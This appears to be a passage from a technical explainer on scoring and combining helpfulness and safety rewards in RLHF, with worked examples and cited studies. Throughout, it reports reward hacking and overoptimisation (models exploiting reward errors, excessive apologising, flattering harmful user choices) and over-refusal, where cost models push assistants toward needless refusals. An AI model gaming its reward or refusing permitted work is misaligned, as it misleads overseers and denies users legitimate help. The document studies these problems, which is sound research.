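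The results on dangerous requests are clearer evidence for scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Adding helpfulness labels to the harmlessness labels reduced accuracy on these requests from 95.8% to 41.6%. Even when the models trained on both sets of labels ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero, so a fixed safety penalty would affect them more than it would affect a reward with wider gaps between scores.

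Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the neurons most active on each kind of data. About half of the neurons identified for one goal were also identified for the other, compared with 30% by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by about a point at most. They conclude that the two goals compete for the same parts of the network.

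This competition may affect larger reward models less. With the smallest model in one family, accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF labels was about 70% after training on either kind of label alone and 64% after training on both. With the largest, the figures were about 74% and 73%. Reward models in current use are often much larger, so limited network capacity is a weaker reason for separate scores than being able to change the safety penalty without retraining the helpfulness reward.

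### Optimising beyond the labels

So far, training has mostly favoured unsafe answers because they really are helpful. Strong optimisation also favours answers that the reward model overrates.

Suppose the wireless question has a fourth answer, D, which is a long and polished set of instructions that doesn't work. Raters have never seen anything like it, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 10. Answers like D are too rare for this error to affect accuracy on ordinary test pairs. The reference model writes D once in a million times and otherwise divides its answers evenly between A, B and C. The ideal trained model writes D only 0.3% of the time with a β of 1, but 78% of the time with a β of 0.5.

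*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this problem a reward-model generalization gap, the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the answers used to collect labels and how well it does so on the optimised model's answers. Ranking accuracy on held-out labels measures only the first, so it can stay high while the reward becomes less reliable during training.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the best-known experiment on the problem, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023. They optimised answers against an imperfect reward model and evaluated them with a stronger one that stood in for human judgement. Under strong optimisation, the stronger model's scores eventually fell, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling.

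For best-of-n sampling, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives the true reward as

d₀ + d₁√K − d₂K,

where K grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, the number of answers generated, and d₀, d₁ and d₂ are constants fitted to the data. The square root rises quickly at first, so early optimisation helps. The gain over d₀ peaks when √K = d₁/(2d₂) and disappears when K is four times as large. Because K depends on the logarithm of n, multiplying K by four means raising n to the fourth power. If the best result comes from choosing among 10 answers, choosing among 10,000 would be no better than taking one at random.

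DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that DPO shows the same pattern, sometimes before the first pass through the training data ends.

In Kim and colleagues' evaluation, Safe RLHF probably scored well on one public reward model because it had been trained against a nearly identical one. On that reward model, Safe RLHF scored 10 out of 10 for helpfulness, while the DPO model trained on helpfulness labels scored 4.85. On the other public reward model, with the scale set so that the DPO model scored 10, Safe RLHF averaged 3.2 over three runs. A developer should therefore evaluate a trained model with new human labels, or at least with a reward model built from different data.

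Reward errors can also favour answers that look cautious. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to answers containing apologies. The assistant apologised more and more until training collapsed. Overoptimising a helpfulness reward therefore doesn't always produce more harmful answers, and a falling rate of harmful answers doesn't prove that the reward is working as intended.

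*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a training recipe for reasoning models, reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the developers drew prompts only from that data. They also found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar answers better.

If the prompts are restricted so that few labels cover dangerous requests, reinforcement learning will include few of those requests as well. The assistant's behaviour on them will then depend on what it generalises from ordinary requests, and the Tanwar and Atanasova results suggest that it may generalise a preference for answering.

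The calculation with answer D describes an ideal end point that real training may never reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses a simplified language model and proves that wrong rewards for answers the starting model rarely writes have little effect on training. A one-in-a-million answer rarely appears among the samples, so the algorithm can rarely reinforce it. This guarantee weakens quickly as training continues, because the answer's initial probability must shrink exponentially with the length of training for the guarantee to hold.

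This result makes it important to look at the answers a model already writes fairly often. More than half of the answers from Kim and colleagues' starting model were harmful. Training a model like that on a helpfulness reward can make it less safe just by making its existing harmful answers more frequent.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested how far a model's earlier safety training protects it. They trained 11 assistants, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to satisfy simulated users. Half the users wanted approval for harmful choices, and the rest were open to sensible advice. The reward measured immediate satisfaction, not long-term harm. One trained assistant said "Go for it!" to a user who hoped to become a model and was considering smoking to stay thin.

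The effect of model size depended on the setting. When the assistant acted as a life coach, larger models tended to give less harmful encouragement to the users who wanted approval (the rank correlation between size and harmful exploitation was −0.84). When it acted as a general chatbot giving advice, larger models tended to be more exploitative (+0.81). Many of the larger models in the life-coach setting got high rewards with safe answers, for example by adjusting their tone or personalizing the advice. A helpfulness-only reward does less harm when a safe answer can get almost as high a reward as an unsafe one.

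Eshuijs and colleagues found that the assistants kept some of their earlier caution because they learned only from answers they had written themselves. Training on answers from other sources bypassed that protection. DPO on a fixed set of pairs can also bypass it, because when the preferred answer is unsafe, training raises the probability of an answer the model might never have written on its own.

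## Scoring safety separately

A helpfulness reward only has to rank the answers to a prompt, and the unknown constant in each prompt's rewards doesn't affect the ranking. A safety score must also identify which answers are unsafe, so that a developer can penalise them. Comparisons can't do this because they only show which of two answers is safer, and both may be safe or both unsafe.

A cost model gives more harmful answers higher scores, with zero as the border between safe and unsafe. Suppose it scores the wireless answers 2 for A (the working instructions), −2 for B (the lawful alternatives) and −3 for C (the bare refusal). Adding 3 to each score gives 5, 1 and 0. Both sets of scores predict exactly the same comparisons, but the second set puts B on the unsafe side.

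*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that comparisons are a poor substitute for safety labels. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and it judged 82.2% of the answers marked as safer to be unsafe. In 49,388 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, it judged 87.2% of the losing answers to be safe. Only 11.8% of all the pairs had a safe winner and an unsafe loser. The exact figures depend on one model's judgement, but a developer who treated every winner as safe and every loser as unsafe would mislabel many answers.

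### Five ways to score safety

The simplest method is to train a classifier on individual answers that raters have marked safe or unsafe. The classifier outputs a number whose sign shows whether it classifies the answer as safe or unsafe.

A developer can instead fit a Bradley–Terry model to harmlessness comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a safety reward model of this kind, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and trained on pairs that experts annotated for safety violations. Such a model can rank answers by harm, but its zero point is arbitrary. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every losing answer is obviously bad, the comparisons may teach little more than coarse refusal.

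Raters can grade the severity of harm as well as its presence. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues define minor harm as short-term and recoverable without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs professional or government intervention, and severe harm does widespread, lasting damage, often to whole groups. The classifier they trained on these grades identified the correct level in 47% of minor, 85% of moderate and 64% of severe cases. Even when it got the level wrong, it could still flag the answer as unsafe.

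The last method is to write down the rules and have a model check answers against them. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a safety reward model that adapts to whatever policy the developer supplies.

| Method | Information needed | Does zero mark the safety border? | Does it rank two unsafe answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classifier | A label for each answer | Yes | Only by the classifier's confidence |
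| Pairwise cost model | Comparisons | No | Yes |
| Hybrid cost model | Labels and comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| Graded severity | A level for each answer | Yes | Only if their levels differ |
| Written rules | A policy and a model to apply it | Yes, as the policy defines it | Only if the policy grades harm |

Whether an answer counts as safe depends on the policy as well as the answer. *CourtGuard* (2026), which adapts safety judgements to written policies, reports that some PKU-SafeRLHF labels flipped under stricter rules. Most of the affected answers neutrally presented facts that could help someone do harm.

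Raters find single answers easier to judge than pairs. BeaverTails (Ji et al.) reports that raters agreed on 81.68% of safety labels but only 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. Part of the difference probably comes from pairs that differ little in harmlessness, such as two polite refusals.

### Deriving the hybrid cost model

Dai and colleagues start from the Bradley–Terry formula, with cost c in place of reward and "more harmful" in place of "more helpful":

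P(A is more harmful than B) = σ(c(A) − c(B)).

They then add a term for each safety label. If raters judged A more harmful than B, and marked A unsafe and B safe, the loss for the pair is

−ln σ(c(A) − c(B)) − ln σ(c(A)) − ln σ(−c(B)).

The first term depends only on the difference between the two costs. The second is small when A's cost is well above zero, and the third is small when B's cost is well below zero.

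The label terms look like an ordinary classifier's loss, but they are also Bradley–Terry terms. Each safety label acts as one more comparison, between a real answer and an imaginary answer, y₀, that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The probability that A is more harmful than y₀ is σ(c(A) − 0) = σ(c(A)), and the probability that y₀ is more harmful than B is σ(0 − c(B)) = σ(−c(B)). Nobody has to write y₀, because only its cost enters the formula.

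These extra comparisons remove the free constant. With costs of 2 for A and −2 for B, the three terms add up to 0.27. With costs of 5 and 1, the first term is unchanged, but the total rises to 1.34 because B's cost now has the wrong sign.

The labels determine only the sign of a cost. Raters never mark an unsafe answer as less harmful than y₀, so this is another case of separation, and the size of the costs depends on the training settings.

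### How accurate it is

Dai and colleagues trained a cost model in each of their three rounds and a fourth on data from all the rounds.

| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Safety classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| All rounds | 70.44% | 85.83% |

As with the helpfulness models, disagreement between raters probably kept ranking accuracy close to its limit, which is about 79% here.

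Classification accuracy fell by about ten points after the first round. The later rounds used adversarial prompts and a safer assistant, so more answers probably lay near the border between safe and unsafe. At 85% accuracy, about one label in seven was wrong on the kind of answers that later training produced.

The zero of the cost model seems to match human judgement on average. Ji and colleagues asked people to grade answers for safety on a scale where 3 or below meant unsafe, and the model's zero fell between grades 3 and 4.

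Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reached a similar design by starting with a pairwise reward model and adding a safety classification term. This raised the share of unsafe answers that scored below the cut-off from 73.0% to 90.4% without reducing average ranking accuracy, which went from 63.7% to 64.5%.

### Is a plain classifier enough?

Dai and colleagues also trained an assistant using a safety classifier's output as the cost. GPT-4 judged that this improved harmlessness much less than the hybrid did. They explain that the comparisons give training a direction, and the labels show whether the assistant has met the safety limit.

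This explanation is plausible for prompts where all of an assistant's answers are unsafe. A classifier is trained only to label them all unsafe, so its scores need not reflect which is worst. A cost model trained on comparisons can reward the least harmful answer, and training can improve from there.

However, the experiment used one 7-billion-parameter assistant, and later work is more favourable to classifiers. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) trained assistants on a safety classifier's score alone. After training, the small model refused almost everything, but the larger ones improved according to a language model acting as judge. This shows that a classifier's score can be a workable training signal, though not that a classifier is as good as a hybrid.

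### The objection to pairwise training

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the comparisons do harm. When raters compare two safe answers, they have to mark one as more harmful, and training raises its cost. With K answers to a prompt, there are K safety labels but K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so the paper argues that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero.

Its example has two safe answers. The first is very safe, with a cost fixed at −0.9, and raters always judge the second more harmful. If there are two comparisons for every safety label, as when all pairs of five answers are compared, the best-fitting cost for the second answer is about 0.1, which classifies it as unsafe.

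The calculation doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues use. Their loss includes both answers' safety labels every time a pair appears, so an answer that appears in four pairs contributes four label terms. The label terms grow as fast as the comparisons. With one of each, the second answer's cost c minimises

−ln σ(c + 0.9) − ln σ(−c),

which gives c = −0.45, on the safe side.

The same holds for any number of answers if each has its own entry in a table of scores. When a safe answer's cost reaches zero, each label term pushes it down by σ(0) = 0.5. Each comparison with a safer answer pushes it up by σ of the safer answer's cost, which is less than 0.5 if that cost is negative. Comparisons with more harmful answers push it down further. The cost therefore settles below zero unless the labels contradict each other, for instance when raters judge a "safe" answer more harmful than an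 "unsafe" one.

In a second calculation, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model ordered correctly. The paper enters the safe answer as the more harmful one, reversing the convention of Dai and colleagues. With the answers in the correct order, the same costs give a loss of about 0.44.

The objection does apply to a purely pairwise cost model, which has no label terms to keep the scores of safe answers below zero. It could also apply, more weakly, to a hybrid model. A neural network uses the same parameters to score every answer, so noisy comparisons of nearly equal answers could distort the border between safe and unsafe answers in ways that would not occur if each answer had its own independent score.

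### What the replacement classifier achieved

In the best-known example in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer says that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scores this harmless answer at 0.80, and the paper's own classifier scores it at 0.05. The first score is a cost, which classes an answer as harmful above 0, and the second is a probability, which does so above 0.5. The logistic function converts the cost of 0.80 to a probability of 0.69, so the two models do disagree, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

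The paper presents the example as evidence that the Safe RLHF model reacts to alarming words, so it doesn't test whether pairwise training caused the mistake.

The researchers built the classifier by fine-tuning the last six layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They counted anything that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. They then gave 1,000 prompts to two assistants, one trained with Safe RLHF and one with their method, and used cost models and human experts to evaluate the answers.

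| Assistant | Cost model | Answers marked safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | New classifier | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| Safe RLHF | Hybrid | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| New method | New classifier | 898 | 842 | 56 |
| New method | Hybrid | 230 | 217 | 13 |

The hybrid's "safe" labels were correct about as often as the classifier's. But the hybrid rejected at least 628 answers from the Safe RLHF assistant that the experts considered safe. The classifier accepted far more good answers, but also nine times as many unsafe ones from that assistant.

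On XSTest, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, the classifier scored 0.91 and 0.96 on the two assistants' answers, and the hybrid scored 0.07 and 0.32. A score of 0.07 is surprisingly low for a model with about 86% accuracy on its developers' own data. The hybrid marked almost everything unsafe, including correct refusals. A misplaced zero threshold would produce this pattern even if the costs still ranked answers well. A developer could check by choosing a new threshold on a few hundred labelled answers.

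People preferred the new assistant to the Safe RLHF one in 54.4% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59.5% for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. The researchers changed both the cost model and the penalty method, and left separating the two effects to future work. The results are a good reason to test a cost model on unfamiliar answers, but they don't show that pairwise training made the Safe RLHF assistant worse.

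### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

DeepSeek trained a large reasoning model using comparisons between answers for helpfulness and labels on individual answers for safety (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 66,000 pairs of answers | 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe |
| Training method | Pairwise | Each answer separately |
| Text judged | Final summary only | Reasoning and summary |
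| Questions used in reinforcement learning | 66,000 | 12,000 |

An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the more helpful answers. It judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with an average score difference above 1 and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers. Keeping only clear-cut pairs reduces noise but makes the fitted reward gaps larger than they would be on a full range of pairs.

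DeepSeek assigned each general question to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and scored the answers with only that set's reward instead of adding the two scores together. If the wireless question were in the helpfulness set, A would get a high reward and no safety penalty. If it were in the safety set, B and C would both count as safe, so training would do little to favour the constructive answer over the refusal.

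This arrangement also makes the safety score's zero point less important during training. The algorithm samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average, so a constant added to every score cancels out. The zero point becomes essential when a developer combines safety with helpfulness, for example by penalising only answers that score above zero.

The developers used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

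### Which unsafe answers survive

Every safety score is sometimes wrong, and optimising for helpfulness makes some of the errors much more common. Suppose an assistant can write 1,000 equally likely answers to the wireless question. Of these, 600 are safe and have a helpfulness reward of 1. The other 400 are unsafe. Half of them give working instructions and have a reward of 3, and half give clumsy instructions and have a reward of 1. A classifier misses 5% of the unsafe answers at random, so it passes 10 of each kind. The penalty is large enough to eliminate every unsafe answer the classifier catches.

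The table shows what the ideal trained model writes.

| β | Safe answers | Missed working instructions | Missed clumsy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation, caught answers removed | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 87.7% | 10.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 51.9% | 47.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The unsafe answers that the classifier misses are the most helpful ones. At β = 0.5, the trained model writes unsafe answers almost half the time, although the classifier still catches 95% of the unsafe answers that the original model could write.

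A 5% miss rate has the same effect as a penalty of β × ln 20, or about 3β, on every unsafe answer. At a β of 0.1, this is 0.3 units of reward, however large the nominal penalty is. Cutting the miss rate to 1% would raise the effective penalty only to 0.46.

Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness. Suppose each sampled answer has a 1% chance of containing working harmful instructions that the safety scorer misses, and that such an answer outscores every safe one. The system then selects a harmful answer about 10% of the time with 10 samples and 63% of the time with 100.

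Real classifiers often miss more than 5% of unsafe answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF data, Ji and colleagues report that their classifier missed 6% and Meta's Llama Guard 2 missed 13%. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) cites Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4, which missed 31% of unsafe content in an internal test and wrongly flagged 11% of safe content.

A classifier's misses are also unlikely to be random. *CourtGuard* describes borderline answers that give useful facts in a neutral tone. These are easy to mistake for safe answers and may well be more helpful than crude instructions. Suppose the classifier in the example missed 9% of the working instructions and 1% of the clumsy ones. Its overall miss rate would still be 5%, but at a β of 0.5 the share of unsafe answers would rise from 48% to 62%.

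A developer should therefore measure the miss rate on the answers that training favours. People can relabel a sample of the trained model's high-reward answers whose safety scores passed the threshold, and repeat this as training continues. A stricter threshold would catch more unsafe answers but also reject more safe ones, as the hybrid did in the expert comparison.

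## Combining the two scores during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer. The simplest way to get it from a helpfulness reward r and a yes-or-no safety label s is to subtract a fixed penalty:

r − C·s,

where C is the size of the penalty (and not answer C, the bare refusal). Only answer A, the working instructions, is unsafe in the running example, so only its reward of 3 changes. The lawful alternatives in answer B stay at 1 and the refusal at −1. The table gives the ideal trained model's behaviour when the reference model writes the three answers equally often.

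| Penalty C | A's reward after the penalty | A at β = 1 | B at β = 1 | Refusal at β = 1 | A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | −2 | 4.2% | 84.4% | 11.4% | under 0.1% |

A penalty of 1 leaves A ranked first. A penalty of 3 puts it below B but above the refusal, and a penalty of 5 puts it last, though at β = 1 the model still writes it 4.2% of the time. A penalty of C multiplies the odds of A relative to any safe answer by e^(−C/β). When β is small, the model therefore shifts almost abruptly from A to B as C passes 2, which is A's lead over B.

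The penalty doesn't change the relative probability of two safe answers, so B stays 7.4 times as likely as the refusal in every row at β = 1. The same holds for two unsafe answers. If every answer the assistant samples for a prompt is unsafe, all their scores drop by C, and training still favours the most helpful one.

### How large the penalty must be

Kim and colleagues derive a penalty large enough to keep the total probability of unsafe answers below a chosen level ε. They take the worst case, in which every unsafe answer has the highest possible reward, r_max, and every safe answer has the lowest, r_min. If the reference model gives safe answers a total probability of at least δ on every prompt, the trained odds of an unsafe answer are at most

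((1 − δ)/δ) · e^((r_max − r_min − C)/β).

Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) and solving for C gives

C = r_max − r_min + β·ln((1 − δ)/δ) + β·ln((1 − ε)/ε).

The first part of the formula cancels the largest possible advantage in helpfulness. The second makes up for a reference model that rarely writes safe answers, and the third pushes the remaining probability down to ε. For a reward range of 4, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the two logarithms are 4.6 and 6.9, so the penalty is about 5.2 at β = 0.1 and 15.5 at β = 1.

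This penalty is sufficient but often larger than necessary. In the running example, where the reference model writes safe answers two-thirds of the time, the formula gives 10.2 at β = 1, but a penalty of 8.8 is enough to bring A down to 0.1%. Prompts designed to trick the assistant need a larger penalty. If the reference model answers such a prompt safely only one time in a million, the required penalty is 24.7 at β = 1 and 6.1 at β = 0.1.

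Kim and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, but when one kind of answer always wins, the labels set no upper limit on the reward gap. In the earlier table-of-scores calculation, A's lead over a refusal that it always beat grew to 7.6 after 1,000 updates. A penalty of 5.2 leaves A ahead by 2.4. At β = 0.1, that lead multiplies A's odds by about 26 billion, so even if the reference model wrote A only once in a million times, the trained model would almost always write it. With further fitting, A's lead would eventually exceed any fixed penalty.

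A developer can cap the reward, but then all answers above the cap are treated as equally helpful. Kim and colleagues instead make the penalty infinite, so every safe answer beats every unsafe one, whatever the gap in helpfulness. They achieve this by swapping labels in the preference data. However, an infinite penalty makes mistakes in the safety labels more serious. A safe answer wrongly marked unsafe is ruled out entirely, while an unsafe answer that the safety score misses still receives no penalty.

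### A penalty that adjusts during training

Dai and colleagues avoid choosing the penalty in advance. They maximise the average helpfulness reward subject to a limit on the average cost, where the cost model gives positive scores to unsafe answers. The assistant trains on

r − λc,

where c is the answer's cost and λ is a number called a Lagrange multiplier. When the average cost of recent answers is above the limit, λ rises and safety counts for more. When the average is below the limit, λ falls.

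The logarithm of λ changes at each step by α·λ·(average cost − limit), where α is a step size. In the second and third rounds of training, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. When λ is 1, an average cost 2 units above or below the limit raises or lowers λ by about 8%. Dai and colleagues also divide the combined training loss by 1 + λ, so that a large λ doesn't make each update to the assistant larger.

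A multiplier that is too large causes a problem that a fixed penalty on unsafe answers doesn't, because a cost model also distinguishes between safe answers. The combined scores below use the earlier costs (2 for A, −2 for B and −3 for the refusal).

| λ | A | B | Refusal | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 | −0.7 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| 5 | −7 | 11 | 14 | Refusal |

B ranks first only when λ is between 0.5 and 2. Above 2, the refusal ranks first because its slightly lower cost score outweighs B's greater helpfulness, even though both answers are safe.

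Dai and colleagues compared their adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest weights sacrificed safety for helpfulness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but did worse than the multiplier on both helpfulness and safety. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and its tendency to rate safe answers as more helpful could have affected the ranking.

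The comparison also leaves open whether the multiplier has to change during training. For the ideal trained model, a limit on average cost has the same solution as some fixed weight, provided that some model can keep the average cost strictly below the limit. Adjusting the multiplier is a way to search for that weight, and the seven fixed weights may have missed it. A weight that works with one pair of scores may also fail with another. Kim and colleagues tested a method that calculates the multiplier first and then keeps it fixed during training. In the version that used language models in place of separate reward and cost models, a multiplier of 1.0 gave 87.9% harmless answers. In the version that used reward and cost models, a multiplier of 0.9 gave 45.1%.

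In 2023, training that included the adjustable multiplier cut the share of harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the final model also scored 364 Elo points higher than the starting model for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. New labels and newly written adversarial prompts contributed to these gains, so they can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

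### What an average limit permits

Dai and colleagues first set a stricter goal, that no answer should have a cost above zero. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. The limit on the average is much weaker. An assistant that writes A half the time and B half the time has an average cost of zero and so meets a limit of zero, as does one that writes A 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time.

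Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024). In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, so the very safe answer offsets the unsafe one and the average is −2.5. Compensation can also reward needless caution. If training lowered the refusal's cost from −3 to −8, perhaps by adding warnings, the assistant could write A 80% of the time and still meet the limit.

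Their remedy, RePO, replaces each answer's cost with max(c, 0), so a safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. The half-A, half-B assistant now has an average cost of 1, which exceeds the limit. The multiplier also never falls. It grows by an amount proportional to the average positive cost until it reaches a ceiling.

The change also removes the drift towards refusals in the running example. B and the refusal keep their helpfulness rewards of 1 and −1 for any multiplier λ, while A's score is 3 − 2λ, so B has the highest score whenever λ is above 1.

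Peng and colleagues trained two assistants on Peking University's public data. The table gives each trained model's average cost before negative values were replaced, the share of its answers with a cost of zero or less, and the change in its average helpfulness reward.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Answers at or below zero | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 |
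| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 |

Llama trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost well below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the limit on average cost did not make the model safer, while training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

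The figures in the table come from the cost model that RePO was trained against, which favours RePO. RePO still did better in a separate check by GPT-4, mostly on other prompts. GPT-4 judged 72.03% of answers from the RePO version of Alpaca safe, compared with 51.16% for Safe RLHF.

Peng and colleagues prove that their formula is equivalent to a limit on every answer, but only if the multiplier can grow without bound. If the multiplier has a ceiling, an answer just over the border loses little reward. With a ceiling of 10, an answer with a cost of 0.1 loses only 1 unit, which wouldn't stop A. A fixed penalty on every answer marked unsafe doesn't shrink near the border, but it treats mild and severe harm alike.

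*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also keeps only the positive part of the cost, but during training it averages the costs across answers first. The answers with costs of −10 and 5 would therefore incur no penalty. According to the paper, the method enforces safety on average rather than for each answer because a limit on the worst answer would probably make training brittle.

According to its main theorem, a fixed weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit, where R_max is the largest absolute value of the reward. This holds when rewards run from 0 to R_max. If they run from −R_max to R_max, an answer can gain up to 2R_max by breaking the limit, so the weight must be twice as large. The required weight depends on the range of rewards within a prompt. Adding 100 to every reward would raise R_max by 100 without changing what the assistant gains by choosing A. The paper's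 experiments use a moderate weight, not one calculated from the theorem.

### Confidence in the average

The average cost of a sample of responses can meet the limit by chance. To guard against this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin to the average cost during training, based on how much the costs vary. They then test the trained model on held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can keep the previous model.

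The procedure guarantees that the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most δ. The developer chooses this δ, which is different from the one in the penalty formula. With δ set to 0.1, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials on a small model, and none returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty successes would be unsurprising even if the true failure rate were 9%. In GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts, a model trained with their method beat its Safe RLHF counterpart on helpfulness 55% of the time and lost 30%. On harmlessness, it won 46% and lost 29%.

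The guarantee covers only the average cost. Suppose an assistant writes A 45% of the time and B 55%. Its average cost is −0.2, and with 4,000 test answers the upper bound on that average is about −0.16. The assistant therefore meets a limit of zero with high confidence, even though 45% of its answers are unsafe.

The limit itself is also a problem. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety-label terms that fix its zero, so an arbitrary constant in the scores could turn a pass into a failure. A developer could avoid both problems by applying the same kind of test to the share of answers that people mark unsafe. If people marked none of 3,000 answers to new prompts unsafe, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.1%, as long as users' prompts resembled the test prompts.

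### Sums, products and thresholds

The lack of a fixed zero point causes similar trouble for the helpfulness score. Comparisons determine each prompt's rewards only up to an unknown additive constant, and whether that constant matters depends on how the two scores are combined.

In a sum such as r − C·s, the additive constant shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, so it cancels and doesn't change the ideal trained model. The same is true of r − λc.

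The arbitrary constant in the helpfulness rewards doesn't cancel when we multiply them by safety scores. In this example, A has a safety score of 0, the two safe answers each have a score of 1, and we multiply each answer's safety score by its helpfulness reward. The three sets of helpfulness rewards below fit the raters' choices equally well.

| Rewards for A, B and the refusal | Products | Highest |
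|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 | B |
| 5, 3, 1 | 0, 3, 1 | B |
| 1, −1, −3 | 0, −1, −3 | A |

In the last row, the unsafe answer wins because multiplying by zero raises it above two negative numbers. Even when all the rewards are positive, adding a constant to them changes how much safety counts. If A had a safety score of 0.9, its product would be 2.7 and B's would be 1. With 100 added to each reward, the products would be 92.7 and 101, so B would win.

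A threshold on r fails for the same reason. A rule that accepts only answers with a reward above zero would keep A and B in the first row, all three in the second, and only A in the third.

A fixed safety penalty also has less effect when raters are less noisy, because the fitted rewards are then further apart. Setting the penalty therefore requires knowing the unit of the reward. Multiplying the reward by the safety score avoids this problem, since doubling every reward doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged, but it requires knowing where the reward's zero is.

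A developer could set a zero point by subtracting the reward of a deliberately useless answer to the same prompt. If that reward were −2, A, B and the refusal would score 5, 3 and 1, and these scores would not depend on the constant. But a useless answer loses nearly every comparison, so the gap between its reward and the others is the one the comparisons determine least precisely. Asking raters to grade answers on a fixed scale, as in the work of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, is more reliable. Mapping r to the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function is not enough, because the result still depends on the constant.

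### The switching rule in Llama 2

Meta's *Llama 2* uses one of the two scores for each answer instead of adding or multiplying them. If developers have tagged a prompt as likely to provoke unsafe answers, its answers receive the safety score, which is higher for safer answers. On other prompts, an answer receives its safety score if that is below 0.15 and its helpfulness score otherwise.

The threshold applies to the safety score, which Meta trained partly on safety labels, so the constant in r cannot change which answers fall below it. On Meta's test data, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of unsafe answers fell below it. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would be scored on helpfulness alone.

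The arbitrary constant in the helpfulness rewards can change the ranking when the rule compares answers on different sides of the safety threshold. Meta converts each score from a probability to log-odds before training. Suppose the wireless question is untagged and A has a safety score of 0.10. This is below the threshold, so A's reward is that score in log-odds, −2.2. B and the refusal pass the threshold and keep their helpfulness rewards of 1 and −1, so A ranks last. Subtracting 4 from every helpfulness reward for this prompt would fit the raters' choices equally well, but B would then score −3 and the refusal −5, so A would rank first.

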